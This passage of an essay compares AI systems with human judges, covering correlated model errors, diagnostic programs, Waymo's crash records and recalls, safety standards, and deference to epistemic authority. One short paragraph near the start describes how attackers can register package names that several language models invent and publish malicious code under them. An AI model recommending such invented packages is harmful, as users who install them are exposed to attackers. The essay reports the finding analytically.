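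Kohli estimates that ten people would be equivalent to 5.8 independent judges on the same items. That comparison favours people, because the study used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and many of the items were ambiguous. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models that judge other models' answers were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Using different models helps somewhat, because their errors had an average correlation of 0.24, compared with 0.36 to 0.39 for two versions of one model that differed only in the random start of their training.

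Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions, much higher than the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper cites from other research on human forecasters. An event that surprises everyone makes every forecast wrong in the same direction, so part of the 0.77 would appear even if the models had nothing in common.

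Attackers can also exploit mistakes that models share. Programmers install ready-made packages of code by name, and language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 and found 104 names that all five invented. An attacker who can register one of these names can publish malicious code under it, which users of any of the five models might then install.

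A person is less likely than a second AI model to make the same mistakes as the first. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five language models, all now outdated. Four of the five models did better than the average physician. But when a model missed the correct diagnosis, an individual physician gave it 30% to 38% of the time. Two models were also more likely to agree on a wrong diagnosis than a model and a physician were. Editors may have picked the cases partly for their teaching value, so the rates could differ in a clinic.

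Even when mistakes differ, they may not be independent, because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment with 27 independently developed versions of a program. In a million tests of each, the versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to count shared errors before adopting a model. In their worked example, doctors are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If those errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). If both are wrong in 1.5%, the model will catch fewer of the doctors' mistakes than the two error rates suggest. The hospital has to collect the two sets of answers separately. In a sample from one trial they cite, the model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases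 when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first.

### Errors people would not make

Hospitals have had a long time to learn what mistakes doctors make. They limit shift lengths because tired doctors make more errors, and they ask a second nurse to check certain doses. A language model doesn't get tired, but as Amoei and colleagues point out, it may change its diagnosis when someone gives it the same facts in a different order. It may also accept a dangerous assumption in the question, or give a different answer when asked the same question again. A hospital that designed its checks around tired doctors may have none that would catch these errors.

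Some strange errors are easy to catch because they are strange. Anyone who saw a picture of an overturned school bus labelled "snowplough" would ignore the label. Catching such errors can reverse the comparison of expected losses. Suppose that staff catch a share c of the system's severe errors before they do any harm, but catch none of those in the human column. The system's loss per 100 cases is then 4.5 + 50(1 − c), which falls below the human loss of 19.9 once staff catch about 70% of the system's severe errors.

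However, an error's oddness only helps if someone sees the answer in time, and nobody checks a driverless car's decisions before it acts on them. Many of a language model's errors don't look odd. The 104 package names, for example, presumably looked plausible to the programmers who received them. Staff who reject whatever looks strange will also reject some correct answers that they would never have thought of, and those answers may be why the system outperforms them.

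### Who bears the errors

If the hospital used its program for everyone, the total number of wrong answers would fall, but patients with scars would get more wrong answers than they do from the doctors. It is not clear whether those patients would have grounds to complain.

One argument against complaints from patients with scars is that the program improves everyone's chances before anyone knows who has scars. A patient who would have agreed to the program at that point has no grounds for complaint if she turns out to be unlucky. This is persuasive for a patient whose scars nobody could have known about, but most patients know whether they have had an operation, and the hospital can ask them.

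The program raises the risk of a wrong answer by 22 percentage points for patients with scars and lowers it by 8 points for everyone else. Someone who adds up the errors will favour the program, since it prevents 72 among the 900 patients without scars and causes 22 among the 100 with them. Some moral philosophers instead compare people's complaints one at a time. On that view, the scarred patients have the strongest complaint, because each of them loses more than any other patient gains. The hospital doesn't have to settle this dispute, because it can send scarred patients to the doctors. If it doesn't, their complaint is stronger, since the hospital could have removed their disadvantage with little burden on anyone else.

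Now suppose that the program were right for 92% of scarred patients and 98% of the others, while the doctors were right for 90% of both groups. The program would be less accurate for scarred patients than for other patients, but still more accurate than the doctors, so rejecting it to protect scarred patients from unequal treatment would harm them. They could still complain to the developers if a few hundred more scans of scarred patients in the training data would have closed the gap between the two groups.

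Errors are more serious when they fall on the same people every time. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms rank the same applicants for the same job and each interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable, since 20 perfect models would all reject the same three-quarters of applicants. But if one model wrongly rejects a good applicant, the next firm's model is likely to make the same error.

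Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that applicants may benefit on average when firms use the same model, because firms hire about as many people and those with offers have more firms to choose from. Even if that is right, a better average doesn't answer an applicant whom every firm rejects, because she objects to how the errors are distributed.

### The cost of preferring people

Many patients would rather have a doctor read their scan than a program, even if the program is more accurate. The case against a hospital that acts on this preference is that more patients would die. If it reads 100,000 scans a year and its doctors are right 90% of the time, while the program is right 95% of the time, using doctors gives 5,000 more wrong answers a year. If one wrong answer in 100 leads to a death, 50 more patients die each year. The hospital could match the program's accuracy by paying several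 doctors to read each scan, but that would leave less money for treating other patients.

In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, senior physicians working without AI mostly gave the right diagnosis in 23 of 40 cases of rare bone and joint disease. The model Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly gave it in 36, including all 23 that the physicians got right. Relying on the physicians alone would have lost 13 correct diagnoses. Forty cases are too few to show that the model would never miss something the physicians could see.

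The hospital could reply, purely on the basis of outcomes, that the program's errors may be more severe. If the program's 5,000 errors include more fatal ones than the doctors' 10,000, the program causes more deaths. A critic can accept this and compare expected loss instead of the number of errors. The hospital then has no excuse whenever the doctors' expected loss is higher.

Correlation is also a reason to expect worse outcomes if errors do extra damage when they occur together, as in the example of the recalled patients. But even after counting that damage in the expected loss, a hospital might prefer the steadier readers to avoid the worst years. This is risk aversion, like buying insurance while expecting to pay in more than you get back. It can be reasonable, but the hospital should work out how many extra errors it is accepting in an average year.

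Accountability is harder to classify because it is only partly about outcomes. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) argues that even if driverless cars are safer than the average driver, a death raises a moral dilemma about whom to blame, because nobody can prosecute a car for criminal negligence. Accountability can affect outcomes, since people who may have to answer for their mistakes have a reason to be careful. But a bereaved family may also want someone to explain what happened and admit fault, even if that won't prevent another death.

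The family's wish to hold someone responsible deserves respect, but it is a weak reason to choose the less accurate reader, since someone at the hospital can be held responsible for the program's results too. Few patients about to have a scan would accept twice the risk of a wrong result to have a person to blame.

People also worry about whether anyone can correct a machine's mistakes. This too is about outcomes, but over years rather than on the next scan. It doesn't always favour people, because a software update can reach a whole fleet faster than anyone could retrain that many human drivers. In April 2026 an empty Waymo driverless taxi drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), the company recalled 3,791 vehicles because of the software defect. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet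 after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that all of them had an interim update by the day of the incident.

Later recalls show the limits of such corrections. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they might drive into closed construction zones on freeways. It had no fix ready, so it kept the cars off freeways, Motor1 reports. In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars, partly because some had entered closed freeway lanes (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). When cars share software, a company can send a repair to all of them at once, but they all have the same fault until the repair works.

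Correction also requires people who can recognise a mistake and take over. A hospital that dismissed its doctors as soon as the program beat them might have nobody left to do either. The hospital could reasonably keep relying on its doctors for a few months while the program reads the same scans separately, to find out which errors the program makes and how often they are severe. But if the program is better, six months of this would mean 2,500 extra wrong answers, so the hospital should decide in advance what it needs to learn and when it will stop.

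## Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Driverless taxis have tested AI against human performance on a far larger scale than any hospital could. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has offered rides without a human driver since 2020, and a federal order requires it to report its crashes. Its cars do the same job as human drivers on the same streets, but the human baseline is still hard to establish because many people never report their crashes.

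### From 736 reports to a crash rate

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. It found that Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had about 900,000 in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

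The researchers couldn't directly compare the crashes that companies reported with those that human drivers reported, because the reporting rules differed. Until 2025, the federal order required companies to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. People generally have to tell the police only about crashes that injure someone or do more than about $1,000 of damage. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), many drivers don't report even these crashes, for example to avoid higher insurance premiums. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported.

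Teoh and his colleagues started with 1,692 records from several companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They dropped two that had no usable description, along with any that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or involved no real crash, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. For each of the remaining 736, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. The answer was always yes if an airbag had gone off, and probably no if someone had complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they didn't.

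They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymos without a human driver. The rest involved other companies' cars or Waymos with a person supervising.

The result depends heavily on these judgements. The 736 crashes include 372 that involved driverless Waymos, and the crash rate varies widely with how many of them count:

| Crashes counted | Number | Per million miles |
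|---|---|---|
| All reported Waymo crashes | 372 | 7.4 |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 |
| Human drivers, police-reported | 901,525 | 4.06 |

Comparing all 372 of Waymo's reported crashes with police records would make its cars appear to crash nearly twice as often as people, but the researchers judged only 17% of those crashes serious enough to report to the police. That share would have to be 55%, or about 203 crashes, for Waymo's rate to match the human one. Among the crashes the researchers rejected, from all companies, 16% showed some sign of police involvement. If that share also holds for driverless Waymos and all of those crashes should have counted, Waymo's rate rises to about 2.3, still 44% below the human rate.

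The results by city are less even:

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin figure is based on only two crashes, so Waymo's true rate there could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. In San Francisco, the human figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. If the city's streets are more dangerous than the suburbs', the comparison is unfair to Waymo. In Phoenix, the comparison probably favors Waymo, because Arizona's damage threshold for a police report is only $300, which increases the number of human crashes on record.

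### Waymo's own figures

The IIHS data end in 2024, and Waymo has driven far more since then. Waymo publishes results for 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row amounts to about three crashes where average human drivers would have had 58.

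Waymo has an interest in these figures, since it sells the rides and needs permission to expand. But it takes its crash counts from the reports it must file with the federal regulator, and it publishes the data so anyone can repeat the calculation. Peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. The IIHS researchers also had to use Waymo's mileage figures. They couldn't calculate rates for the other companies, which publish little or no mileage data, so we can't judge from either comparison whether a Tesla or Zoox taxi is safe.

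Waymo counts outcomes that are easy to identify in both sets of records, such as a deployed airbag, so it doesn't have to judge crash descriptions. It raises the human benchmark for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people don't report. If it does this by dividing the police figure by 0.68, the uncorrected benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82%. The airbag comparison has no such correction and gives nearly the same result as the corrected injury comparison.

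The choice of area makes a bigger difference. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues calculated. Waymo's benchmark covers only the places where it operates, gives more weight to the parts where its cars drive most, and adds unreported crashes. This is a reasonable way to estimate what would have happened if people had driven those miles, but it makes Waymo look much better. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 90% below its own benchmark and 47% below Teoh and colleagues' benchmark. The second comparison is rough because the two benchmarks cover different years, but it suggests that how large Waymo's advantage is remains much less certain than whether it has one.

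Driverless cars can look worse than they are when a company's crash rate is compared with national statistics, which often count crashes rather than crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A company's rate is like the second figure, because it includes every crash that any of its cars was in. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, and the fair benchmark for driverless cars is 3.3.

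### Roads, empty cars and other drivers

Waymo's cars did not use freeways without a driver during the IIHS study, so the researchers excluded freeways from the human figures too. They couldn't match the remaining roads by speed limit. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. None of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was above 45 mph, compared with a fifth of the human ones. Nobody publishes how many miles people or Waymo's cars drive at each speed limit, so these shares don't show which is safer on a given kind of road. They suggest that Waymo's lower injury rate may partly reflect driving on slower streets.

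Empty cars also explain part of Waymo's lower injury rate. The car was empty in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes, and 81% of those crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% when someone was inside. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag results are just as good. This is a strong argument against the idea that empty cars explain most of the difference.

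Empty cars also add traffic. If a Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than a human driver, it can drive up to about five and a half miles for each human-driven mile it replaces before total injuries rise. That leaves a wide margin when it replaces another taxi. Replacing a train journey or a walk may remove little crash risk, so the same margin doesn't apply.

#### Involvement and fault

Both studies count crashes regardless of who caused them. In July 2026, a crash in Los Angeles critically injured a woman. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), Waymo says another car struck a pedestrian, swerved into the opposite lane and hit the Waymo vehicle. Such a crash counts against Waymo even if no driver could have avoided it.

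Teoh and colleagues thought the Waymo was, or might have been, the main cause of only 10 of the 64 crashes. The Waymo was standing still in 28 of the 64. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 later crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

It would be unfair to compare those 10 crashes with all human crashes, since human drivers are often blameless too. If human drivers are the main cause of half the crashes they are in, they cause about 2 crashes per million miles, while Waymo causes at most 0.2. On that assumption, Waymo's advantage appears even larger when counting only the crashes each causes than when counting all the crashes each is in.

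It is still worth counting every crash a car is involved in, because a car can provoke crashes for which nobody would blame it. A taxi that often brakes for no clear reason will get hit from behind, and the driver who hit it will usually be held legally at fault. Waymos ran into the car in front 91% less often than people did. Other cars ran into the back of Waymos 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars, but with only 13 such crashes, this could be chance. There is no sign that Waymos get hit from behind more often than human-driven cars, although they avoid these crashes less well than other kinds.

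#### The average driver and the attentive one

The human figures include drivers who were drunk, texting or half asleep. Teoh and colleagues point out that this compares Waymo with how people actually drive rather than how well a person could drive. The average is the right baseline for predicting how the number of crashes would change if Waymos replaced a cross-section of traffic, but it is too low for a passenger whose alternative is a sober, experienced taxi driver.

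Nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate per mile. Based on the IIHS figures, they would have to crash 68% less often than the average driver to match Waymo. If they crashed half as often as the average driver, Waymo's rate would still be 37% lower than theirs.

Waymo also compares its cars with a model of an alert driver in particular situations. In January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who had run out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica. According to Fox News' *Driverless Waymo vehicle strikes child in California* (2026), Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that a fully attentive person would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Because impact energy rises with the square of speed, a car moving at 14 mph would hit with more than five times the energy of the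 same car at 6 mph.

This comparison, which starts when the child appears, shows that the car reacted faster than a person would. But a careful driver who saw a double-parked SUV outside a school at drop-off time might already have slowed down, and a fast reaction can only partly make up for a lack of foresight. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* reports that federal investigators are asking whether the car showed the caution that people expect near a school.

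#### Software that changes during the count

Every figure for Waymo combines many versions of its software. The mileage is fairly recent, since the total grew from about 170 million miles at the end of 2025 to 271 million six months later, but a combined figure could easily hide a bad update. If a new version had twice as many injury crashes per mile as the old ones and drove 10 million miles before anyone noticed, the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69. Waymo says that it evaluates each version separately before release, and that splitting the mileage into short periods would leave too few crashes to analyse. Both points are reasonable, but the public record is still mostly evidence about versions that came before the one now on the road.

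### Deaths

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, started from the American average of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, which gives the highest plausible rate after a record with no failures, a fleet has to drive

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

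without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no worse.

Waymo's 271 million miles nearly reach that number, but they include a fatal crash. Humanoid Liability, a website about legal claims over robots, describes a crash in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a man died. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after the period Waymo's figures cover, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Neither account suggests the Waymo was to blame, but the national average includes deaths of this kind, so a fair comparison has to include them for Waymo too. With one death in 271 million miles, the highest plausible rate is about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human average.

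However, that average covers every kind of road in the country and counts deaths instead of drivers involved in fatal crashes. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. On the streets they cover, human drivers were in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have been in about one fatal crash during the study and about six over its 271 million miles. It had none during the study, but cars no safer than human drivers would have had about a one in three chance of the same result.

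The longer record could be better evidence. If average drivers would have had six fatal crashes, the chance of having at most one is about 2%, at most two about 6%, and at most three about 15%. The conclusion therefore depends on whether there were one or two other fatal crashes that got little news coverage, and on whether 2.2 is the right benchmark for cities such as Atlanta, which the study didn't include. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to judge deaths separately, and combines them with serious injuries. Similar crashes cause both, so its low rate of serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, though it doesn't measure them.

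### Failures that crash rates miss

Some of Waymo's worst mistakes have no effect on any of these figures. Waymo issued a recall in June 2026 after 13 incidents in which its cars drove into freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the federal road safety regulator, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp on two days in April, and on one day in May seven cars near San Francisco drove between traffic cones into lanes where people were working. The software had failed to recognise the construction zones or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

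One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his robotaxi sped up among the construction signs and he thought he and his fiancée were going to die (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The car eventually left the freeway, and nobody was hurt.

These incidents don't appear in Waymo's published comparison, because it covers only surface streets and counts only collisions. They are still evidence of danger, because a mistake that causes no collision one time may cause one the next. Correlated errors would also explain why seven cars made the same mistake in a day.

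Waymo began installing new software on June 16 and returned to freeways on June 25. On November 5, three of its cars entered another closed construction zone near San Francisco, and the next day one tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in other states too.

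School buses are a similar case. Drivers must stop when a bus has its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin listed 19 times Waymos had passed stopped buses, once while a pupil was still in the road. At least five came after Waymo said an update had solved the problem. In November 2026 the federal regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations in question came after the update. This suggests that it can take much longer to find out whether an update has fixed a fault than to install it.

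None of this contradicts the good results on ordinary streets. Incident counts that ignore mileage can also make driverless cars look worse than they are. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per mile was falling. Using a narrower reference class makes sense when there is a reason to. California let Waymo keep driving on surface streets, where the evidence is good, and stopped it on freeways, where it had repeatedly made the same dangerous mistake. A hospital that sends only its scarred patients to doctors follows the same policy.

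### How much better is enough?

Some people think driverless cars should be allowed on the road as soon as they are slightly safer than the average driver. The best-known argument for this comes from another RAND study, *The Enemy of Good* (2017) by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. They modelled introducing driverless cars when the cars were 10% safer than people, compared with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In most of their scenarios, introducing the cars early saved more lives. Waymo cites RAND's work to explain why it doesn't wait for perfect technology.

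Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers kill 4,000 people a year on journeys that driverless cars could take over. Cars that are 10% safer would save 400 lives a year. If it takes ten years to develop cars that are 75% safer, waiting for them instead of using the 10% safer cars would lead to 4,000 more deaths. Driverless cars may also improve faster if they are introduced early, because their developers learn from what happens on the road.

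The argument depends on the public tolerating the 3,600 deaths a year that the early cars still cause. Teoh and colleagues note that two notorious crashes shut down whole programmes. One of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. In the example, the better cars would save 3,000 people a year, so a backlash that delayed them by 16 months would cancel the entire gain from early deployment.

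It also assumes that someone knows the early cars are 10% safer. A fleet would have to drive about 25 billion miles to show a 10% difference in deaths with 95% confidence, even if the number of deaths exactly matched expectations. A regulator who wants to allow such cars early will have to rely on injuries, minor crashes and simulations, and assume that deaths follow the same pattern. That assumption is fairly safe for a car with 80% fewer injury crashes, but if the reduction is only 10%, a slight excess of the most severe crashes could make the car less safe overall than human drivers, as the calculations of expected loss showed.

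#### Legal standards

British law sets a higher standard than the average driver. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who make the average worse. The principles must also aim to make the roads safer overall. British courts already apply a similar standard to people, who commit an offence if their driving falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver.

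Crash statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest, so officials need another way to decide what a careful driver would have done. Many countries apply UN Regulation 157 to systems that steer and brake on motorways. Its guidance describes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a danger, such as a car cutting in, and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h the car travels about 19 metres in that time. The system should avoid any collision that the model driver could have avoided.

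Such a model tests reactions well but, like Waymo's account of the Santa Monica crash, may not capture foresight. The legal standard is broader. A careful and competent driver doesn't pass a stopped school bus or drive between cones into a group of workers, so a car that does either falls short of the standard on those occasions, even if its crash rate is excellent. This seems to be an advantage of the British standard over comparing averages alone, provided regulators don't treat every lapse as a reason to ban a car that is safer overall.

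California requires test miles and a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a vehicle is safe. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that under rules from April 2026 a manufacturer of ordinary-sized vehicles must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. At the human rate in the IIHS study, an average driver would have about 0.2 police-reported crashes in 50,000 miles, so a car could crash several times as often as people do and still get through each phase without a crash. The test miles may expose gross faults, but the evidence of safety has to come from the safety case and monitoring after the cars are in service. Since July, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*, police can issue notices to companies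 whose cars break traffic laws, which should create a record of mistakes that don't end in crashes.

#### What the public demands

People tend to demand more than these rules do. In a 2019 paper based on a survey of residents of a Chinese city, Peng Liu and colleagues concluded that people would tolerate the risk of driverless cars only if they were four or five times as safe as human drivers, which means a rate 75% to 80% lower. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate was 68% lower for crashes that people would report and 81% lower for injury crashes. It therefore meets the standard for injury crashes but not for the broader group, and nobody can yet say whether it does for deaths.

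Other demands concern human control more than crash rates. Teamsters (2026), a union whose members drive trucks, cites a poll in which four in five California voters supported a law requiring a human safety operator in every self-driving truck and delivery vehicle. The union wants such a law to protect jobs, and the poll is weak evidence of what voters think about taxis or how they would weigh a known difference in deaths. By contrast, the head of an association of state road safety officials complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting human drivers' record.

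People have good reason to ask for more than a small improvement on the average driver. Suppose that a careful driver crashes half as often as the average person. If she switches to a driverless car that crashes 30% less often than the average person, her crash rate goes up by 40%. She could reasonably refuse, even though the same car would greatly reduce the risk from a drunk driver who switched to it.

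Far more people believe they are careful drivers than can be right. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found in 2021 that most Americans rated their own driving above average, and that those who rated it highly wanted driverless cars to be safer. Many people who would refuse a driverless car would therefore be safer in one. A careful driver also benefits when worse drivers switch, since they might otherwise hit her, so she has good reason to want driverless cars on the road well before they are safe enough for her to switch too.

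## When to let the system's judgement replace one's own

A passenger in a driverless taxi leaves the driving to the car, but a doctor using an AI screening program usually has her own reading of the scan and must decide what to do when the program's answer differs from hers. She could drop her reading and accept the program's answer, or she could take both into account. Philosophers were debating whether laypeople should make the same choice with human experts long before AI systems began to outperform doctors.

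### Can a program be an authority?

*Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) discusses several definitions of an epistemic authority, a source whose views deserve special weight. On the fullest definition, a source is an authority for someone on a subject if she correctly believes that it is able and willing to help with her questions about the subject, and it is able to help because it is in a substantially better position than she is to answer them. An authority needn't be an expert. For example, a grandmother who knows little zoology can be her grandchild's authority on how fish breathe.

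Someone who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time, because the gap is too small. According to Jäger, the gap needed depends on the circumstances, including the stakes. The program leads the doctors by only five percentage points but makes half as many mistakes, so it has a fair claim to authority over them on patients without scars, though the doctors are the better source on patients with scars.

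In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) sets out an argument that no language model can be an authority. According to the argument, an authority must know or understand much more than a novice, which requires beliefs, and language models have none. Rico Hauswald (2025) discusses this argument and avoids its conclusion by changing the definition of authority. On his account, people defer to a system when they treat its outputs as signs of the truth strong enough to settle what they should believe, and outputs are suitable for this if they are reliably connected with the truth.

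Bell objects that this would make a tree's rings an authority on its age, which reduces authority to mere reliability. Mizrahi also rejects the change, partly because a language model can't take responsibility for its answers. They may be right about what "authority" means, but someone who guesses that a felled tree is 50 years old and then counts 80 rings should give up her guess, whether or not the rings count as an authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that people have no duty to rely on highly accurate AI systems, because such systems can't have genuine expertise. The tree example suggests that we should sometimes replace our own opinion with what a source indicates, even if the source has no expertise.

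### Preemption and the track-record argument

Joseph Raz argued that a political authority's commands replace people's own reasons for acting. A driver at a red light, for example, doesn't weigh the light against her own view of the traffic. In 2012 Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to belief. According to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that an authority's belief gives us a reason that replaces our other reasons rather than simply being added to them, which philosophers call preemption. If the authority had believed the opposite, we would have had a reason to believe the opposite.

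*Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) accepts preemption but argues that Zagzebski's defence of it neglects differences between political authority and authority over belief. For example, a red light can make it right to stop, but an expert's opinion cannot make a patient ill. A defence of preemption in belief therefore has to show that it leads to more accurate beliefs.

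The track-record argument tries to do this. If a source is right more often than you are, it says, mixing in your own view will lower your accuracy. Suppose a doctor uses her own reading instead of the program's on a random tenth of scans. The share of correct answers is then

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 94.5%

which is slightly worse than the program's 95%. The more scans she takes over at random, the closer the result gets to her own 90%.

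A doctor who takes over only the scans of patients with scars raises the figure to 97.2%. In general, taking over a share s of the scans changes the overall accuracy by

s(d − a)

where d is the doctor's accuracy on those scans and a is the program's. Their averages over all 1,000 scans don't appear in this formula. Overruling pays only where the doctor is right more often than the program on the very cases she overrules, and the track-record argument says nothing about whether she can find such cases. It shows only that she shouldn't overrule at random.

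The hospital can check this by counting the answers a doctor reverses. Because there are only two possible answers, each reversal either corrects a mistake or creates one. If she reverses n answers and is right in a share q of them, the number of correct answers changes by n(2q − 1), so she improves the results only if more than half of her reversals are right.

### What a less accurate reader can add

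Suppose that a doctor and the program make their mistakes independently. Over 1,000 scans, we would expect the following:

| | Scans | Program right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 860 | 855 | 855 |
| They disagree | 140 | 95 | 45 |

As before, a doctor who knows nothing else about a case should side with the program when they disagree, but with less confidence than usual. Under preemption, she would discard her own reading and still side with the program, but she would be 95% confident in every answer. That is too little confidence when she agrees with the program, which is then right more than 99% of the time, and too much when she disagrees, since it is then right only 68% of the time.

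The hospital can use this difference to decide which scans to recheck. Suppose a second doctor, also right 90% of the time and independent of the others, reads the 140 disputed scans and has the deciding vote. She should get 126 of them right, which raises the total from 950 to 981. The gain would be smaller if she tended to make the same mistakes as the others. But if the first doctor were 95% confident in every answer, she would have no more reason to ask for help with these 140 scans than with the other 860.

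*Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) also argues that preemption gives problematic results, especially when a person already agrees with the authority. In *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz argue that preemption is false given reasonable reliabilist assumptions.

A doctor may also know which of her readings to trust. Suppose she feels certain about half of the scans and is right about 99% of those, but only 81% of the rest. If the program is 95% accurate on both halves, she can raise the number of correct readings from 950 to 970 by overruling it only when she is certain. However, the scans she finds easy may be easy for the program too. If it gets 498 of those 500 right and she gets 495, her certainty isn't a good enough reason to overrule it.

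These calculations treat all errors as equally bad. Suppose, as before, that the program misses 20 of the 200 ill patients and gives 30 false alarms, while the doctors miss 10 and give 90. If their mistakes are independent among ill patients and among healthy ones, the doctor will see disease on about 106 scans that the program marks "no disease". Only about 19 of those patients will be ill, so the doctor should believe that any one of them is probably healthy. But if missing an ill patient is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, she should still call all 106 back, because finding the 19 who are ill far outweighs the 87 false alarms.

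### Evidence the program doesn't have

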